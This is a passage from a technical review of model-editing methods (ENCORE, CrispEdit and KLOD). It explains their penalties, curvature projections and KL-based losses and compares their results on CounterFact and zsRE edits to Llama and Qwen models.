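| With L2 penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| With both (ENCORE) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| AlphaEdit with early stopping | 88.4 | 82.1 | 56.5 |

The L2 penalty mainly helped the model keep its past edits, whereas the KL penalty lowered edit retention in experiments by Huang and colleagues. The model still did much worse on facts about related subjects after editing. Llama 3 scored 89.5% on these facts before editing in experiments by Fang's team, so ENCORE's 60.1% is much closer to guessing than to that score.

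Gupta's team measured the models' general abilities every 1,000 edits with six tests, including tests of general knowledge and of judging the sentiment of a review. With ENCORE, performance stayed close to the original level throughout. Most of the improvement in Llama 2 came from the L2 penalty, while in Llama 3 it required both changes. Each test had only 100 questions, so small losses would be hard to detect.

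The benefit also varied with the dataset and editor. On zsRE, the L2 penalty raised Llama 2's edit success from 79.5% to 88.7% and its score on other questions from 41.8% to 48.0%. In Llama 3, MEMIT succeeded on 96.5% of the zsRE edits, and ENCORE lowered this to 93.2% while hardly changing other answers. When Gupta's team added the L2 penalty to EMMET, Llama 2's score on related subjects fell from 58.1% to 54.4% and its general abilities didn't improve. A stronger penalty made the edits less successful. Gupta's team has no theoretical explanation for why the penalty helps MEMIT but not EMMET.

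These results are the best evidence so far that a plain L2 penalty can help in a long series of edits. But they don't show what L2 alone would do in ordinary fine-tuning, because ENCORE also has an output penalty in each edited layer and calculates its weight changes instead of fine-tuning.

### From a curvature penalty to a constraint

AlphaEdit tries to keep a layer's outputs the same for old inputs, but the rest of the network may ignore some changes in those outputs. *CrispEdit* permits such changes by measuring how sensitive the model's final output is to the edited weights. Like EWC, it uses the curvature of the old loss. EWC adds a penalty to the edit loss, whereas CrispEdit starts from a constraint:

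$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{edit}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta^\top F\,\delta\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $\delta$ is the change from the original weights, $F$ is the curvature matrix and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of damage allowed.

The old loss may still have a slope at the original weights, because developers don't train language models all the way to a minimum. CrispEdit removes this slope by measuring change with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the linear part of the change in the loss. If $z$ and $z'$ are the model's scores for every possible next token before and after the edit, and $p$ and $q$ are the corresponding probabilities, the usual loss $\ell$ gives

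$$\ell(z')-\ell(z)-\nabla \ell(z)\cdot(z'-z)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} .$$

The right-hand side is the KL divergence that FT+KL penalises. CrispEdit therefore starts from the same measure of change as a KL penalty on old inputs, then approximates it with curvature, as EWC does.

To enforce the constraint, CrispEdit trains only in directions where the curvature is low:

1. Run the original model on sample texts, in this case from Wikipedia, and estimate the curvature for each layer to be edited.
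2. Rank the directions by curvature and protect the steepest ones, which together make up a chosen share $\gamma$ of the total.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of edits.
4. Remove the part of the gradient that lies in the protected directions.
5. Take a training step with the rest, then repeat from step 3.

The earlier example, with the old loss $50(a+b)^2$, shows how CrispEdit differs from EWC. The loss is steep when $a$ and $b$ rise together and flat when one rises as much as the other falls. Suppose an edit requires $a=1$, so its gradient points along (1, 0). CrispEdit removes the part of the gradient in the steep direction, which leaves (0.5, −0.5). Training then moves the weights to $a=1$ and $b=-1$, where the old loss is still zero. With EWC's diagonal penalty, the old loss would be 50.

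For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. CrispEdit uses K-FAC, an approximation that builds the matrix from two much smaller ones:

$$F\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\qquad S=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

Here $a$ is the vector entering the layer, $g$ is the gradient at its output, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole other matrix. For a layer of that size, $A$ and $S$ together have 116 million entries. K-FAC keeps many of the interactions between weights in the same layer, which EWC's diagonal omits, but it leaves out interactions between layers and assumes that the inputs and gradients vary independently.

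Each eigenvalue of the combined matrix is the product of one from $A$ and one from $S$, so CrispEdit never has to build the large matrix. If the columns of $U_A$ and $U_S$ are the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, it turns the gradient $Q$ into

$$Q'=U_S\left[(U_S^\top Q\,U_A)\odot M\right]U_A^\top ,$$

where $M$ has a 0 for each protected direction and a 1 for each of the others. The formula rotates the gradient into the eigenvector directions, deletes the protected parts and rotates it back.

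One test used an image classifier small enough to compare K-FAC with the exact curvature. The network learned handwritten digits and then items of clothing. Projection with the exact curvature gave the best trade-off between the two tasks, and K-FAC came fairly close. A projection based only on the layer's inputs, like AlphaEdit's, did worse.

### General abilities and related facts

The main experiments applied 3,000 edits to the version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. For edits and rephrasings, the model wrote its own answers and another language model judged them. The locality test was easier and, like the experiments by Fang's team, supplied the answers. The table shows the CounterFact results as percentages, with general ability averaged over five tests.

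| Method | Edits retained | Success on rephrasings | Locality score | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 1.2 | 1.0 | 89.4 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuning without projection | 12.3 | 6.0 | 47.9 | 39.7 |
| LocFT-BF | 61.1 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 62.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 57.0 | 69.1 | 40.0 |
| CrispEdit, all edits together | 79.4 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 63.4 |
| CrispEdit, groups of 100 in turn | 66.5 | 43.8 | 52.3 | 64.0 |

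The projection prevented almost all the loss of general ability. It also made the edits far more successful on this test, because the model fine-tuned without the projection often repeated its answer endlessly. When asked about a bird's status, that model wrote "endangered species" over and over, which the judge counted as wrong. But under teacher forcing, the same model had retained 99.7% of its edits.

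Locality improved much less. Compared with fine-tuning without projection, CrispEdit prevented about 18% of the loss in the CounterFact locality score and 63% of the loss on zsRE. AlphaEdit had a much better locality score on CounterFact, even though it damaged general ability. One likely reason is that CrispEdit estimates curvature from general text, little of which would depend on the facts closest to an edit. The average curvature can then be low in a direction that strongly affects a few answers.

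When edits arrive in groups, CrispEdit adds the curvature for each finished group to its stored matrices. Later updates then avoid directions that matter to past edits and general abilities, and the edits themselves don't have to be kept. On zsRE, the model retained 71.1% of its edits, compared with 80.5% when it trained on them all together and 3.6% with sequential fine-tuning. This is evidence that stored curvature can partly replace retraining on past edits.

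The method also takes fairly little compute. With the curvature already stored, 3,000 edits took about six minutes on one graphics processor. 100 sample texts were enough to preserve most of the model's general abilities, but ten were not. After 10,000 zsRE edits made together, the model retained 77.4% of them, compared with 0.3% for AlphaEdit.

The choice of $\gamma$ matters more. With $\gamma=0.99$, the projection removed so much of the gradient that Llama 3 retained only 37.8% of its zsRE edits. With $\gamma=0.5$, its general ability after CounterFact edits fell to 52.8. The main results use $\gamma=0.7$ for zsRE and 0.9 for CounterFact, the values that gave the best edit success in tests on those same datasets. The other methods used published settings, so the comparison may favour CrispEdit.

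A smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, lost more of its general abilities. After 3,000 zsRE edits made together, its average score fell from 54.2 to 47.5, mostly because it got worse at following instructions and answering science questions.

The projection also doesn't strictly guarantee the original constraint. The permitted directions can still have some curvature, and many steps along them can take the weights to a point where the original estimate no longer applies. The image experiment recomputed the curvature whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%, but the language-model experiments used an estimate from before editing. The training also used Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. If the rescaling happens after the projection, as the published algorithm suggests, the final step can again point partly in a protected direction.

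### Preserving everything except the new answer

KLOD limits change in the model's outputs, but it doesn't use unrelated inputs as FT+KL does. It measures change on the edited prompts themselves. An ordinary KL penalty there would oppose the edit, so KLOD leaves out the new answer and compares only the relative probabilities of the others:

$$p'(v)=\frac{p(v)}{1-p(y)},\qquad q'(v)=\frac{q(v)}{1-q(y)},\qquad L_{\text{other}}=D_{\text{KL}}(p'\,\|\,q').$$

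Here $y$ is the new answer, $v$ is any other answer, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities before and after the edit. For an answer of several tokens, the method does this separately for each token.

In the running example, the reference model gives May a probability of 0.90, Johnson 0.05 and all other answers a total of 0.05. Without Johnson, May's share is about 95%. If the edit raises Johnson to 0.85 and leaves May with the same share of the remaining 0.15, the penalty is zero. The model can therefore learn the new answer fully without any penalty, as long as the other answers keep their relative probabilities. If Johnson is still at 0.85 but May falls to 0.01 and the other answers rise to 0.14, the penalty is 2.4 nats.

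The edit loss also has a cap. With $q(y)$ for the new answer's current probability, it is

$$L_{\text{edit}}=\max\left(0,\;\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}-\ln\frac{q(y)}{1-q(y)}\right),$$

which becomes zero once the new answer reaches 85%. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability towards 100%. The last part, $L_{\text{prompt}}$, is an ordinary KL penalty on the model's predictions within the question, where no new answer is needed. The full loss is

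$$L=L_{\text{edit}}+0.6\,L_{\text{other}}+1.2\,L_{\text{prompt}} .$$

Jeong and colleagues used it to train one matrix breadth-first, making 25 passes over all the edits in batches of 100. They also tested the parts separately on 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3. The model retained more than 99% of the edits in every case, so the table leaves out edit retention. All figures are in percent.

| Edit loss | KL penalty on the answer | Success on rephrasings | Other predictions unchanged | General ability |
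|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| Ordinary | All answers | 54.2 | 22.6 | 51.5 |
| Ordinary | All except the new answer | 54.4 | 26.8 | 54.1 |
| Capped | None | 61.7 | 2.0 | 44.2 |
| Capped | All answers | 53.7 | 32.9 | 57.7 |
| Capped | All except the new answer | 52.1 | 41.3 | 60.7 |
| Capped, with $L_{\text{prompt}}$ (KLOD) | All except the new answer | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

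Capping the edit loss did almost nothing by itself to preserve other predictions, but it made both kinds of KL penalty work better. This is probably because the edit loss stops competing with the penalty once the new answer reaches 85%, so the remaining training can repair other changes. The ordinary KL penalty provided much of the benefit. Leaving the new answer out of the penalty preserved another four percentage points of predictions with the ordinary loss and eight with the capped one.

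KLOD gained some of its extra locality by giving up success on rephrasings, and the cap controls this trade-off. When Jeong's team raised the cap from 85% to almost 100%, success on rephrasings rose from 47.4% to 62.4%, while the share of other predictions that stayed the same fell from 44.8% to 19.5%. That share was still about ten times as high as without any penalty, and success on rephrasings was also higher, so KLOD's advantage isn't just a result of making weaker edits.

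After the CounterFact edits, 55% of predictions on locality prompts had changed. Only 12 of those 55 percentage points were changes to a word from the edit's new answer. A test that checked only whether new answers had spread to other questions would therefore miss most of the remaining damage.

Several checks support the main result. Across three training runs with different random orders, KLOD preserved an average of 46.5% of other predictions on CounterFact, compared with 1.9% for LocFT-BF. Jeong's team chose KLOD's settings on 500 zsRE edits that they didn't use in the main tests. With 150,000 zsRE edits, KLOD preserved about 60% of other predictions, roughly twice the share LocFT-BF did, and its edit success was still around 90%.

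They also had the model write its own answers to 500 CounterFact prompts. It gave exactly the desired answer to 99.6% of the edited prompts and 48.0% of the rephrasings. But they cut off each answer at the first full stop or line break, which would hide anything false or repetitive that came later. They did not test locality with answers the model wrote itself.

Jeong and colleagues' locality scores aren't comparable with those in *CrispEdit* because their test is stricter, requiring the model's top prediction to stay the same. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 69.1% in *CrispEdit* and 15.8% in Jeong's test, while LocFT-BF scored 44.6% and 1.9%. CrispEdit's score of 55.2% in its own paper therefore doesn't mean that it preserved more answers than KLOD.

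### What each method needs

| | ENCORE | CrispEdit | KLOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Changes to the edited layers' outputs and weights | Movement in high-curvature directions | Changes to output probabilities on edited prompts |
| What it needs besides the edits | A stored matrix for each edited layer, from Wikipedia facts | Stored curvature from sample texts | A copy of the original model |
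| How researchers made the edits | Groups of 100 in turn | All together, or groups of 100 in turn | All together |
| Longest test | 10,000 edits | 10,000 edits, made together | 150,000 edits |
| Compared with FT+KL | No | No | No, but with a KL penalty on edited prompts |
| Compared with EWC | No | No | No |

It is hard to say how much the newer designs improve on the old penalties, because some comparisons are missing. *CrispEdit* argues against adding a penalty to the edit loss because it takes careful tuning and can require a lot of computing, but doesn't test one. Its fine-tuning baseline had no protection against forgetting, so a well-tuned EWC penalty on the same layers might have closed much of the gap between that baseline and CrispEdit. For KLOD, the table that tests each part separately shows that leaving out the new answer helps, but nobody has compared KLOD's penalty with one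 on unrelated questions.

Editing in groups is also easier than editing one example at a time. ENCORE's 10,000 edits required only 100 updates to the weights, and the formula balances the 100 edits in each group against one another. Making the same edits one at a time would require 10,000 updates, each of which could damage earlier edits. For single edits, Gupta and colleagues report only how probable the new answers became.

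KLOD may depend even more on having many edits at once. It needs no old data, so someone could apply it unchanged to a single correction. But in the published tests, the penalties covered thousands of edited prompts during training, which may have protected other answers through shared weights. With one edit, the penalties would cover only one prompt. If edits arrive one after another, the penalties also wouldn't directly protect past edits, because the method doesn't return to earlier prompts.
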